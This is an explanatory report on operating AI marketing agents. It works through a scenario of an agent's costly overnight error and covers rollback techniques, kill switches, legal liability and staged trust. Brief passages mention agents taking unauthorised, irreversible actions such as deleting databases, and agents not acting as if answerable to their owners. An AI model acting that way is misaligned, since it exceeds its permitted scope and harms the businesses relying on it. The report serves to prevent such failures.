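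The agent can also work on a branch, a copy of the database that starts out identical to the original. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neon offers branches for PostgreSQL, and that Dolt, another database, can also merge a branch back into the original. A person could then see that the agent has marked 400 customers on the branch before those marks reach the live data. But a branch covers only the database, so if the agent can still use the email service, its trial emails go to real customers.

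### When the database and the outside world disagree

A database can cancel its own changes because it controls all of them. Several systems can commit together if they all support a protocol such as two-phase commit, in which each system first confirms that it can finish its part and a coordinator then signals them all to commit. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that outside tools don't run such a protocol. If the connection drops during a call, the shop can't tell whether the call worked unless the service offers a way to check or to repeat it safely.

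Suppose a program records a discount code for 400 customers in a shop's database and then sends it to them through an email service. If the database commits the change but the email fails, the shop's records list a code that nobody received. If the program sends the email first and the database change then fails, 400 people have a code that the checkout rejects.

An outbox table prevents most of this. In a single transaction, the program records the codes and adds the email to a table of messages waiting to go out, so the database stores both or neither. A second program reads the table, sends each message and marks it as sent. If it crashes between sending and marking, it will send the message again, so the email service must still recognise idempotency keys. Even together, these methods do not guarantee that every kind of outside action happens exactly once, according to *When AI Agents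 Commit* (2026).

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the keys help agents in 12 simulated workflows, such as renewing a subscription, in which the outside call succeeded but its confirmation got lost. Simply retrying duplicated the action in 53 per cent of trials with two small open models and in 66 per cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much stronger model.

Whether a service recognised repeated requests mattered far more than which model sent them. Adding a key to every request, so that services could identify repeats, reduced the small models' duplicates only to 45 per cent, because just three of the 12 services recognised keys. The researchers then added support for keys to all 12 and tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The agents recovered in 97 per cent of the tasks they could complete when nothing went wrong, and they created no duplicates.

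### Sagas and compensating actions

In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a way to handle tasks that take too long for one transaction. A saga divides the task into small transactions and pairs each with a compensating action, a new action that offsets it. If a transaction fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the ones already completed.

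Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe an agent that books a flight and a hotel but cannot get a car. A saga then undoes the bookings in reverse order, cancelling the hotel and then the flight, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The hotel may charge a cancellation fee, so the result may not match the starting point. *Atomix* (2026) adds a confirmation email to a similar trip. No compensating action can recall the email, so the agent should send it only after every booking has succeeded.

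RAC applies this idea to agents by recording every tool call. If a call fails, RAC retries it or looks for another tool, and if neither works, it runs the compensating actions in reverse order. On complex tasks, leading methods that rely on a language model for recovery needed 1.5 to 8 times as much time and text processing as RAC, or more. If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects, a simplification acknowledged in the RAC paper. This matters for marketing because an email tool would have no compensating action, so RAC could report a complete rollback even though the email was still in 400 inboxes.

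A saga also normally needs a failure to trigger it. On the shop's bad night, every call returned success, so the owner has to notice the mistake and start the repairs.

### Repairing the shop's night

The repairs depend on details that are not yet in the story. Suppose half of the 400 customers the agent marked had returned most of what they bought, so they should never have received the mark or the $10 discount.

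| Action | Compensating action | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the daily budget to $24,000 | Set it back to $200 and restart the campaign | About $6,000 of spending, less the profit on any sales it brought in |
| Marked 400 customers as high value | Restore the old values of the 200 wrong rows from the history table | Anything that people or programs did with the marks in the meantime |
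| Scheduled the discount email | Cancel it, or send a correction if it has gone out | Nothing if cancelled in time; otherwise up to $2,000 in discounts, or some goodwill |

A saga would undo the email first and the budget last. That order makes sense for the email and the marks, because the email tool uses the marks to choose recipients. But the budget doesn't depend on either, and it costs the shop $1,000 an hour, so the owner was right to pause the campaign first.

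If the night's advertising brought in 100 orders with a profit of $32 each, the shop recovers $3,200 of the $6,000 and loses $2,800. It can ask Meta for a refund, although Meta correctly carried out the request it received. The two budget changes may also restart the campaign's learning phase.

Repairing the marks should not overwrite any row that a colleague has changed since 02:20. The owner also has to find out where the marks went. If another program has used them to build an advertising audience and uploaded it to Meta, correcting the database won't change that audience. The shop can upload a new list, but it can't undo the disclosure of the old one.

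If the email is still waiting to be sent when the owner looks, the owner can cancel it without consequence. If it has gone out, the shop must either honour the discount or withdraw it. Honouring it costs up to $2,000 if all 200 customers use it, while withdrawing it means taking back an offer from 200 people who were told they were valued customers. A correction can't be recalled either, so a person should check its text and recipients before it goes out.

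### Holding actions before release

The email was easy to cancel because it had to wait before it went out. A staging buffer creates such a wait deliberately by holding messages and other outside actions until the software has checked them. Chen, Dong and colleagues built and tested a system with such a buffer in *Cordon* (2026). The system, also called Cordon, lets the agent edit a private copy of the files while its outside actions wait in the buffer. At the end of the task, Cordon checks everything together, then either applies the changes and releases the actions or discards them all.

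Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a risky action, such as deleting a large number of files. An agent with no protection carried out the risky action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 and detected five more only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers built these workflows around risks that become visible only across several steps, which Cordon is designed to detect. With Cordon running and every request approved, an average task took about 31 seconds instead of 26.

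A buffer would have let the shop check the marks and the email together in the morning. It would have stopped the $24,000 budget only if the final check had included a maximum or a person had looked at the amount. Buffers work less well when an action depends on the result of an earlier one. For example, an agent can't add advertisements to a new campaign until the platform returns the campaign's identifier, so it can't continue while the request to create the campaign is in the buffer.

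Once the buffer releases an action, Cordon cannot take it back either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems and finds that all of them leave the user to reconcile whatever has already reached an outside service.

### Rollbacks that restore only part

A checkpoint is a saved state that an agent system can return to. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Where one exists, it may undo less than the user expects. The checkpoints in LangGraph and LangChain, two widely used kits for building agents, save the agent's own progress but cannot undo the effects of commands it has run, according to *DeltaBox* (2026). Returning to 02:00 in such a system would erase the agent's record of the budget change, but Meta would keep spending under the new budget.

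Restoring files can be incomplete too. Chen and colleagues undid five kinds of failed task three times each. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 stray differences, and none of the 15 tasks could then continue correctly. Cordon left none, and all 15 could continue correctly.

Guo and colleagues' system, Planarian, restores local files and a remote database together. It saves the old rows before each database change and blocks any request it has no way to reverse. On 50 database tasks, this added only 3 per cent to the total time. However, Planarian assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. Customers update their addresses and place orders at any hour, so a shop would need to add a check for later changes before using this method on its live tables.

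After a rollback, the agent's memory also has to match the restored data. If the shop removes the incorrect marks but the agent still has a saved note that it marked 400 high-value customers, the agent may schedule another email to them the next night. Planarian keeps the agent's memory of the failed attempt so it can avoid repeating the mistake, and adds a message describing the restored state.

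The server that runs the model can also hold out-of-date information, because it may save time by keeping a cache of its calculations on text it has already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment from Zhang and Yang's *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026). An application rejected one line of work and deleted it from the conversation, but the server kept the cache. In 25 of 63 test cases, the deleted material still changed a later decision about where to send a sensitive file, even though the new request did not include it.

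The 63 cases were constructed tests on seven open-weight models, not incidents at real companies. Two models failed all nine of their cases and three failed none. The problem affects services that keep a session's cache after a rollback, but not those that reuse a cache only for text that is still in the request. Rebuilding the cache from the corrected conversation fixed every case. A shop that can't tell how its supplier handles the cache can start a new session after any rollback.

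### What a kill switch leaves running

A kill switch stops an agent from taking new actions, for example by shutting down its software or revoking its access token. If the owner had used one at 02:15, the agent would not have marked the customers or scheduled the email. But the campaign would still have spent about $6,000 by 08:14, because Meta runs the campaign and the budget was already in place. Similarly, a scheduled email will go out on time whether or not the agent is still running.

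Stopping an agent abruptly can also leave a change half finished. No good measurements of kill switches exist, but Sah and colleagues tested faults that interrupted a change partway through. On four workflows, retrying, idempotency keys and a local record of past actions never led to recovery. Checking the outside system before retrying worked in 26 per cent of cases, all in one workflow where the agent could see which part was already complete. A person who stops an agent should therefore expect the outcome of some actions to be unknown.

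The shop can also have its switch freeze the outbox, pause any campaign whose budget the agent has raised since the last review, and list every request without a confirmation. These steps need a login other than the agent's, because the switch may have just revoked the agent's token.

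## Who answers for the harm when an agent's decision goes wrong?

The shop's bad night cost about $6,000 in advertising, and Meta bills the shop for it. Whether the shop can pass on any of the loss depends on who else was involved. Suppose the shop had hired a marketing agency to set up the agent, and the agency had connected it using the login of Maria, a shop employee. Seven parties would then have had some influence on the $24,000 budget.

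| Party | Its part in the night |
|---|---|
| The shop, as deployer | Gave a vague instruction and set no maximum budget |
| The agency | Set up the agent without testing a budget change |
| Maria | Lent her login and was asleep |
| The reviewer | Could have refused the change, if the shop had an approval gate |
| The maker of the agent software | Sold a budget tool that didn't check amounts |
| The model's developer | Trained the model that converted dollars to cents twice |
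| Meta | Accepted a budget 120 times the old one |

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 1996 about the "problem of many hands" in computing. When many people contribute to a harm, each can blame the others, and it is hard to find one person whose fault explains all of it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) applies her argument to AI agents and warns that responsibility may become too diffuse to matter. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists several sources for even one agent's action, including the system's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own text, and the output of tools and other agents.

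In the shop's case, the parties also knew different things. The software's maker knew the budget tool took cents, and the shop knew it never meant to spend more than $300 a day. Either fact could have prompted a check, but each party could assume another had already checked. Nissenbaum's remedies included explicit standards of care for software and strict liability for its producers, who would pay for harm from defects even if nobody proved carelessness.

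Andreas Matthias described a different problem in 2004, which he called the responsibility gap. People normally hold someone responsible only for what that person could foresee and control. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

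*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) summarises his critics, who disagree about how serious the gap is. Peter Königs doubts that it is a real problem, because he thinks existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap and stresses the duty to put things right afterwards. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the gap into four: who deserves blame, who can explain what happened, who answers to the public, and who has to prevent the next failure.

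The critics have the stronger argument in the shop's case. Anyone could have predicted that an agent would sometimes send a wrong amount, even if nobody could have predicted $24,000, and a maximum would have stopped the error. The shop can therefore still ask who should have set one. The gap in explanation is harder to close, because people may never know why the model converted the amount twice.

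### Blame and the nearest person

When responsibility is unclear, people still tend to blame someone. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls one common result a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest to the machine takes the blame, even if they had little control over the machine, and this protects the technology's reputation. Maria could easily be blamed in this way, because the platform's log may show her name beside the change. So could a reviewer who misses one bad request among dozens, as most people do in tests.

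Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, measured how people reassign blame when an AI cannot legally bear it. They recruited 199 Americans to act as jurors, and each judged two of four stories about accidental harm, one of which involved an AI system deleting a business's data. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that provided it, and the AI itself, then divided it again after being told that an AI cannot legally bear fault.

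About 36 per cent of participants had given the AI some of the fault in at least one story. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that did so, part of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim instead of the company. Some of this would happen if people scaled up the other shares to total 100 per cent. But in 26 of the 95 verdicts where the researchers could test this, the user or victim received more than scaling up would explain. One participant first gave the victim 10 per cent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25 per cent and the user's to 45, while the company's fell to 30.

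A shop that runs a supplier's agent corresponds to the user in the study, and a customer harmed by the agent corresponds to the victim. The participants read short invented stories and judged them individually, so real juries may divide fault differently. A shop can still guard against the same habit in its own inquiries by asking what each person could have changed that night. Maria was asleep and could not have lowered the budget, and nobody had asked her to set a maximum.

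### A proof that shares of blame may not add up

Shah and Kathrotia point out that finding the step that failed is different from deciding who is responsible for it. They cite Tibebu and Shemtaga's mathematical proof that, in some groups of people and agents, no division of responsibility can meet four requirements at once:

- Only those who helped to cause the outcome bear any responsibility.
- Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they did and knew.
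- At least one party has more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 100 per cent.

The proof concerns a loop in which people and agents keep responding to each other. For each agent, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between zero and one. One is the share of its actions that fall outside what its supervisor would approve. The other measures how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let A be the lowest result among the agents in the loop, and n the number of people and agents in it. For some outcomes, each member's foresight is then at most 1 − A, so all the shares together come to no more than

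n × (1 − A)

The most responsibility that all n members can bear together is less than 1 whenever A is above 1 − 1/n. For one person and one agent, the threshold is 0.5. If both of the agent's numbers are 0.8, A is 0.64, and each member can bear at most 36 per cent of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 72 per cent, so at least 28 per cent is left with nobody. More auditing doesn't help unless it also makes the agent less independent.

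The result assumes that each agent's behaviour is roughly a mixture of what a person would want and what the agent chooses independently, and that the loop settles into a stable state. The impossibility also requires people and the agent to react to each other within the same decision. It therefore does not arise when people review an agent's work but the agent doesn't react to them, or on the shop's bad night, when nobody was awake to respond to the agent. Tibebu and Shemtaga's invented examples of a hospital and a trading firm score 0.175 and 0.621, also below the threshold of 0.667. Their tests on 3,000 computer-generated groups confirm that the calculations match the theory, but they have not measured any real company.

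The foresight requirement is also very strict. A driver who takes a one-in-a-hundred risk of a crash could bear at most 1 per cent of the responsibility for it, even if nobody else was involved. Courts do not reason this way, and the law often drops the foresight requirement, for example when it makes an employer pay for an employee's mistake at work. The proof also lets the agent itself hold a share of the responsibility, which the law does not. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that holding a group responsible together could avoid the problem.

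### Companies cannot blame their software

The best-known case about a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over a small refund at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. It replied that a passenger could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. According to another page on the same website, passengers could not apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused the refund.

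Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Missing evidence hurt Air Canada too. The airline relied on its contract terms but never produced them. It also offered no figure for the correct fare, so the tribunal inferred that such evidence would not have helped its case. A shop that cannot produce its agent's records may face the same inference.

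The Air Canada decision has limited weight. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, and Hedley (2024) described it as low-level and its analysis as rather superficial in a note to fellow lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. The case also involved a chatbot that only gave information, whereas an agent can change an account.

California has since made a similar principle law. Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under the new section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This could apply to the supplier, the agency and the shop.

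This does not make any of the seven parties automatically liable. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill restates the general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, so a claimant usually still has to prove carelessness. Defendants cannot blame the machine, but they can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it. They can also argue that others were at fault, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

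The argument that a deployer could not have foreseen the harm is getting weaker. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that deployers know, or ought to know, that agents can take unauthorised, irreversible actions, because such incidents have been published. After agents deleted databases at SaaStr and PocketOS, a business would struggle to say that it could not have foreseen this risk.

Suppliers may also face claims. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Mobley v. Workday, in which a federal court in California let a claim proceed in July 2024 on the basis that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent. Nguyen and colleagues report that, in discrimination cases about consequential decisions, a 2026 Colorado law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

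US states differ in how much each party at fault can be made to pay. Suppose a customer loses $10,000, a court finds the supplier 80 per cent at fault and the agency 20 per cent, and the supplier is bankrupt. The customer can collect only $2,000 from the agency under proportionate liability, but the full $10,000 under joint and several liability. An agency that uses a small supplier's agent may have to pay for that supplier's mistakes.

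### Contracts that an agent makes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, covered automated contracts long before language models existed. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person's review, which fits an AI agent well. Under Section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions or reviewed them. The shop therefore cannot get out of the $24,000 budget just because nobody there approved it.

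Section 10 protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program, such as a customer who orders 11 pairs of shoes instead of one and gets no chance to correct the order. To qualify, the customer has to report the mistake promptly, return the shoes and not have benefited from them. The section does not protect a shop whose own program makes the mistake.

The section also covers two parties that have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If only one party follows it, and the procedure would have caught the error, that party can avoid the effect of the error. If neither provision applies, the general law of mistake applies. A court will usually release a party from its own mistake only if the other side had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. Meta received a valid request and delivered the advertisements, so the shop's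 case would be weak.

### Advertising claims and unsolicited email

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive advertising in the United States, even if the advertiser didn't mean to deceive. An advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it. If the shop's agent writes that a cushion relieves back pain, the shop must already have evidence for that. An advertising agency that helped create the advertisement can also be liable if it knew or should have known that the claim was false.

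The CAN-SPAM Act, the main US law on commercial email, requires an honest subject line, a postal address and a way to opt out. Senders must honor an opt-out within ten business days. Penalties can exceed $50,000 for each email, so an agent that wrongly resets the consent field for 400 customers could create a large liability. A business cannot transfer its duty to comply by contract, and the company whose product the email promotes and the company that sends it may both be liable. EU rules are stricter and generally require prior consent, except for offers of similar products to existing customers.

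### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, people usually have the right to ask for human intervention and to contest the decision.

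Most marketing decisions don't reach this threshold. According to guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, targeted advertising typically has no significant effect, but it can if it exploits someone's weaknesses. Their example is a person in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans and falls further into debt. Personalised prices can also qualify if they are so high that they effectively stop someone from buying.

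A label in a database may itself count as a decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a business could not avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having its agent label customers and another program act on the labels. A person's approval takes a decision outside Article 22 only if that person has the authority to change it and actually considers it. Since reviewers often approve bad requests, a record of their clicks is weak evidence that they considered the decisions.

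The EU's AI Act imposes heavier duties, mainly on "high-risk" systems. Providers must build in automatic logging and let people oversee the system, stop it and override its output. Deployers must assign oversight to competent people and keep the logs for at least six months. High-risk systems are either safety components of regulated products or systems intended for listed uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing. The list covers agents that target job advertisements or assess people's creditworthiness, but not an agent that advertises shoes.

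The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses, so a business with such a system should confirm which date applies.

The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects, much as Nissenbaum recommended. No US state has such a rule for AI products, according to Nguyen and colleagues. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It excludes property used solely for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. It therefore doesn't cover the shop's advertising bill or a customer's missed discount.

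### What contracts and insurance change

The law leaves most purely financial losses to contracts, so the shop's chances of recovering money depend largely on what it signed. Advertising platforms generally make the account holder responsible for what happens in the account. Meta makes advertisers solely responsible even for changes made by its own AI, as Rijo reported.

Software suppliers usually cap their liability, often at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Suing for negligence rarely avoids the cap, because many US states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties to a contract. The shop is most likely to get better terms by negotiating before it signs, for example by asking for a higher cap on losses from actions outside the agent's agreed limits.

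An agency that exceeds the authority its client gave it is generally liable to the client for the loss. The client may still have to pay the platform, which had good reason to think the request was authorised. The agency agreement should therefore state the maximum budget, which actions need approval, who pays for spending above the maximum, and who keeps the logs. A phrase such as "manage our campaigns responsibly" leaves these points open to dispute.

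Insurance may not cover the loss. General liability policies mainly cover other people's claims for injury, damaged property and certain advertising offences, such as copying a competitor's slogan. They don't usually pay for a company's own overspending. Cyber policies often require an attack or a security failure, but the shop's agent used a valid token. An agency's professional liability policy is more likely to pay, because it covers clients' claims about poor work.

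Some insurers are also withdrawing cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, including one for advertising offences. A shop should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers an unauthorised action by an AI agent.

### How developers and deployers should divide the work

The law mostly assigns responsibility after something has gone wrong. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report that divides up the work of preventing harm. The report is not binding, but a court or a client could use such guidance as evidence of what a careful business does.

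| Task | Developer of the agent | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access | Restrict permissions to the current task and check calls before they run | Set the limits for its own business and decide which actions need fresh approval |
| Identify the agent | Build credentials that show who authorised it and for what | Manage those credentials and review them when the agent or model changes |
| Test before use | Build realistic tests of the agent's behaviour | Decide what the agent must pass and how much freedom it gets |
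| Allow a stop | Build a stop control that the agent cannot tamper with | Decide when to use it |
| Keep people involved | Let the agent pause and ask for a decision | Match the kind of review to the risk of each action |

The developer generally builds each control, and the deployer adjusts it to the business. Model developers also have duties, such as giving notice of material changes to their models. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep oversight and audit trails consistent across the group.

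Under this division, both the supplier and the shop fell short, because the supplier sold a budget tool that didn't check amounts and the shop never decided on a maximum. According to the companion report, methods for pricing agent failures and attributing responsibility are still immature, which may partly explain insurers' caution.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that worked among several people, found that people and agents often treated an agent's owner as the responsible party, but the agents did not reliably behave as if they answered to that owner. An owner can therefore be answerable for an action that somebody else requested, which is another reason for a deployer to restrict who can give its agent instructions.

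### The overspend

Meta can charge the shop the full $6,000, but a court would normally award the shop no more than its net loss, which is about $2,800 after subtracting the profit on the extra sales.

Suppose the shop bought the agent directly from a supplier for $100 a month, under a contract that caps liability at a year's fees. The shop can recover at most $1,200, and only if it proves that the supplier broke the contract. The supplier will reply that the shop set no maximum. Recovering money from the model's developer is even harder, because the shop probably has no contract with it.

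If an agency ran the agent under an agreement that banned budgets above $300 without written approval, the shop can instead claim the whole $2,800 from the agency. The agency would then have to pursue the supplier itself. If the agreement set no limit, the shop would have to show that the agency was careless, for instance by never testing a budget change.

Inside the shop, the owner should answer for the loss, since the owner wrote the vague instruction and could have set a maximum. Maria should not, even though her name is in the log. The shop can avoid this confusion by giving the agent its own login and naming one person who is responsible for its limits and has the authority to change them.

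### A customer who missed an offer

Suppose a customer spent $600 at the shop this year and should have received the $10 discount for everyone who spent more than $500. The shop has two records for this customer, each showing $300, so the agent left the customer out.

In the United States, the customer probably has no claim, because a shop is generally free to choose who gets a discount. In the EU, missing a $10 discount is very unlikely to count as a significant effect under Article 22 of the GDPR. The customer still has other rights under the GDPR, including the right to see their data, have errors corrected and object to profiling for direct marketing.

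The answer could change if the agent had excluded customers by neighbourhood. If most of those excluded belonged to one ethnic group, discrimination law might apply even though nobody intended to discriminate. The type of offer matters too. If an agent automatically refused someone a loan, Article 22 would very probably apply in the EU, and US law would require the lender to give reasons for the refusal.

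Legal action over the missed discount would cost far more than $10, so the customer depends on the shop's own complaints process. A staff member needs access to the agent's records and the authority to merge the two accounts and grant the discount. If the only reply comes from another automated system using the same data, that system will probably repeat the mistake.

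## How is trust in an agent earned, widened and withdrawn over time?

After the $24,000 budget, the shop's owner has to decide what the agent may do the next night. Revoking all its access would also end the sales reports, which it has handled well, but restoring it all would mean relying on an agent whose fault nobody has fixed.

### Trust that matches performance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) calls trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

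Calibrated trust also has to be specific to the task and to the current version of the agent. The shop's agent may be reliable with reports but not with budgets, and a model update may suddenly change that. An owner who trusts the agent equally with everything will probably trust it too much with some tasks and too little with others.

Marketers disagree about how much autonomy AI should have. In a survey for StackAdapt, which sells advertising software, 58 per cent of strategic decision-makers and 34 per cent of hands-on practitioners were comfortable with autonomous AI, according to Hello Partner's *How far will marketers go when it comes to delegating trust*. If both groups had the same systems in mind, at least one of them is badly misjudging how far to trust those systems.

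### Widening permissions in stages

A new agent has no record at the shop, so the owner can give it little access at first and more as it builds a good record. The table shows how this might work for budgets, using illustrative limits.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Report on sales and spending | A month of reports that match the staff's own figures |
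| Drafting | Propose budgets for a person to approve | 59 checked proposals without a mistake |
| Small live changes | Raise a budget by up to $40 a day, below a fixed ceiling of $300 | 300 checked changes without a mistake |
| Larger live changes | Work below a higher ceiling, with approval for anything above it | None, but the permission needs regular renewal |

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) and *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) both set permissions for each skill instead of for the agent as a whole. Under the second design, a sales agent could assess leads with full autonomy while still on trial for negotiating contracts. In both designs, only a person can promote the agent, but software can demote it automatically. This makes sense for the shop, because an agent may need to be demoted urgently at 02:15, whereas a promotion can wait until morning.

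An agent can also gain some permissions without gaining others. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a trading agent that has earned the right to make small trades in a few easily sold investments, but still may not borrow, trade derivatives or transfer funds. Similarly, a good record with budgets doesn't justify letting the shop's agent upload customer lists. The paper also suggests minimum observation periods before an agent is promoted, and waiting periods to stop it from moving repeatedly between levels.

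Meta also advises businesses to widen an agent's permissions "as confidence grows", but Levitan and Patel don't say how much evidence that confidence needs. At a Digiday conference in May 2026, Henry Webster of KSM Media recommended "baby steps", with testing and strict checks. Marketers already let AI analyse results more often than they let it spend money. Digiday's *Marketers embrace AI for social and retail media*, a survey of more than 100 marketers, found that two-thirds of those using AI in social media campaigns had it analyse results, while only 32 per cent of those using AI in campaigns had it buy advertising space.

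Nobody appears to have tested whether staged permissions prevent losses in real advertising accounts. Incident records don't settle the question either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains only one case from ordinary use in which the agent needed approval for its actions, compared with 35 involving semi-autonomous agents and 17 fully autonomous ones. Approval may have prevented incidents, or fewer people may have used agents that needed it.

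Many marketers would hesitate at the last stage even with good evidence. *Only 6% of marketers act on in-platform AI recommendations, StackAdapt finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 78 per cent of the 500 people surveyed accepted AI that acts within rules set by people, but only 50 per cent accepted AI that operates autonomously, even with proven performance. Rijo infers that they worry less about accuracy than about who answers for the outcome. They may also doubt that a good record proves very much, and there is some statistical support for that doubt.

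### What a clean record can prove

The numbers 59 and 300 in the table assume that each action independently has a chance p of being wrong, so the chance of n clean actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record of n actions would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. For large n, this bound is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations.

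| Actions without a mistake | Upper bound on the error rate | Time at 20 actions a night |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | Half a night |
| 59 | 5% | 3 nights |
| 300 | 1% | 15 nights |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 nights |

The first row comes from *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* by Taneja and Weber (2026), whose company makes software that controls agents' actions. They criticise the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. Ten successes can't rule out that the agent fails a quarter of the time.

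Even at the last row's error rate of 0.1 per cent, the shop's agent would make about seven mistakes a year, because it makes about 7,300 write actions a year. Each kind of action also needs its own count. If the agent changes only two budgets a night, 300 budget changes take 150 nights, however many customer records it edits in the meantime.

Errors that occur together weaken the evidence further. All 20 of a night's actions may depend on the same sales table, so one bad figure would spoil them all. In that case, 300 clean actions amount to only 15 independent observations, and the upper bound on the share of bad nights is about 18 per cent.

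The bound also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose one action in 5,000 causes a loss of $50,000. The agent has a 55 per cent chance of completing 3,000 actions without such a loss, yet the risk costs the shop an average of $10 per action, or $200 a night. No realistic trial would reliably reveal this, so the shop needs a fixed limit on the loss. Taneja and Weber never let an agent take some kinds of action unattended, including destructive commands and changes to access rights, because the damage could be permanent however clean the agent's record.

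An action counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a mistake in it. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of mistakes, 300 approvals without a detected mistake support an upper limit of about 1.7 per cent on the agent's error rate, compared with 1 per cent if they caught every mistake. If they catch only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, the limit is above 7 per cent. The record used to decide whether to promote an agent should therefore come from careful checks of a sample of its actions, with results compared against the platform's figures, rather than from approval clicks.

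Restarting the count after each mistake lets an agent pass by trying often enough. Under Taneja and Weber's rule, an agent needs 149 clean approvals in a row to show an error rate below 2 per cent. They calculate that an agent with an error rate of exactly 2 per cent would get there after an average of 965 approvals. They treat that figure as the amount of reviewing the rule requires, but it also means that an agent can pass without meeting the standard. The shop should choose the length of the trial beforehand and count every mistake in it. With one mistake, the agent needs about 475 actions to support "under 1 per cent", compared with 300 if it makes none.

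### Whether newer models are more reliable

A better model may not make up for an agent's short record with a shop. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general office and research tasks and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks. Accuracy rose a great deal over the 24 months, but reliability improved only moderately in customer service and barely on the general tasks.

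Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts. Consistency means getting the same result on repeated attempts, and robustness means coping with faults and reworded requests. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the consequences are. They keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the disasters that an otherwise well-behaved agent causes 1 per cent of the time.

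An agent can be consistent without being successful. Each model attempted every task five times, and the researchers scored its consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. The second agent may be more dangerous for a business, because a trial will quickly reveal a task that an agent always fails, but an agent that fails one time in five will usually pass a single test. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task.

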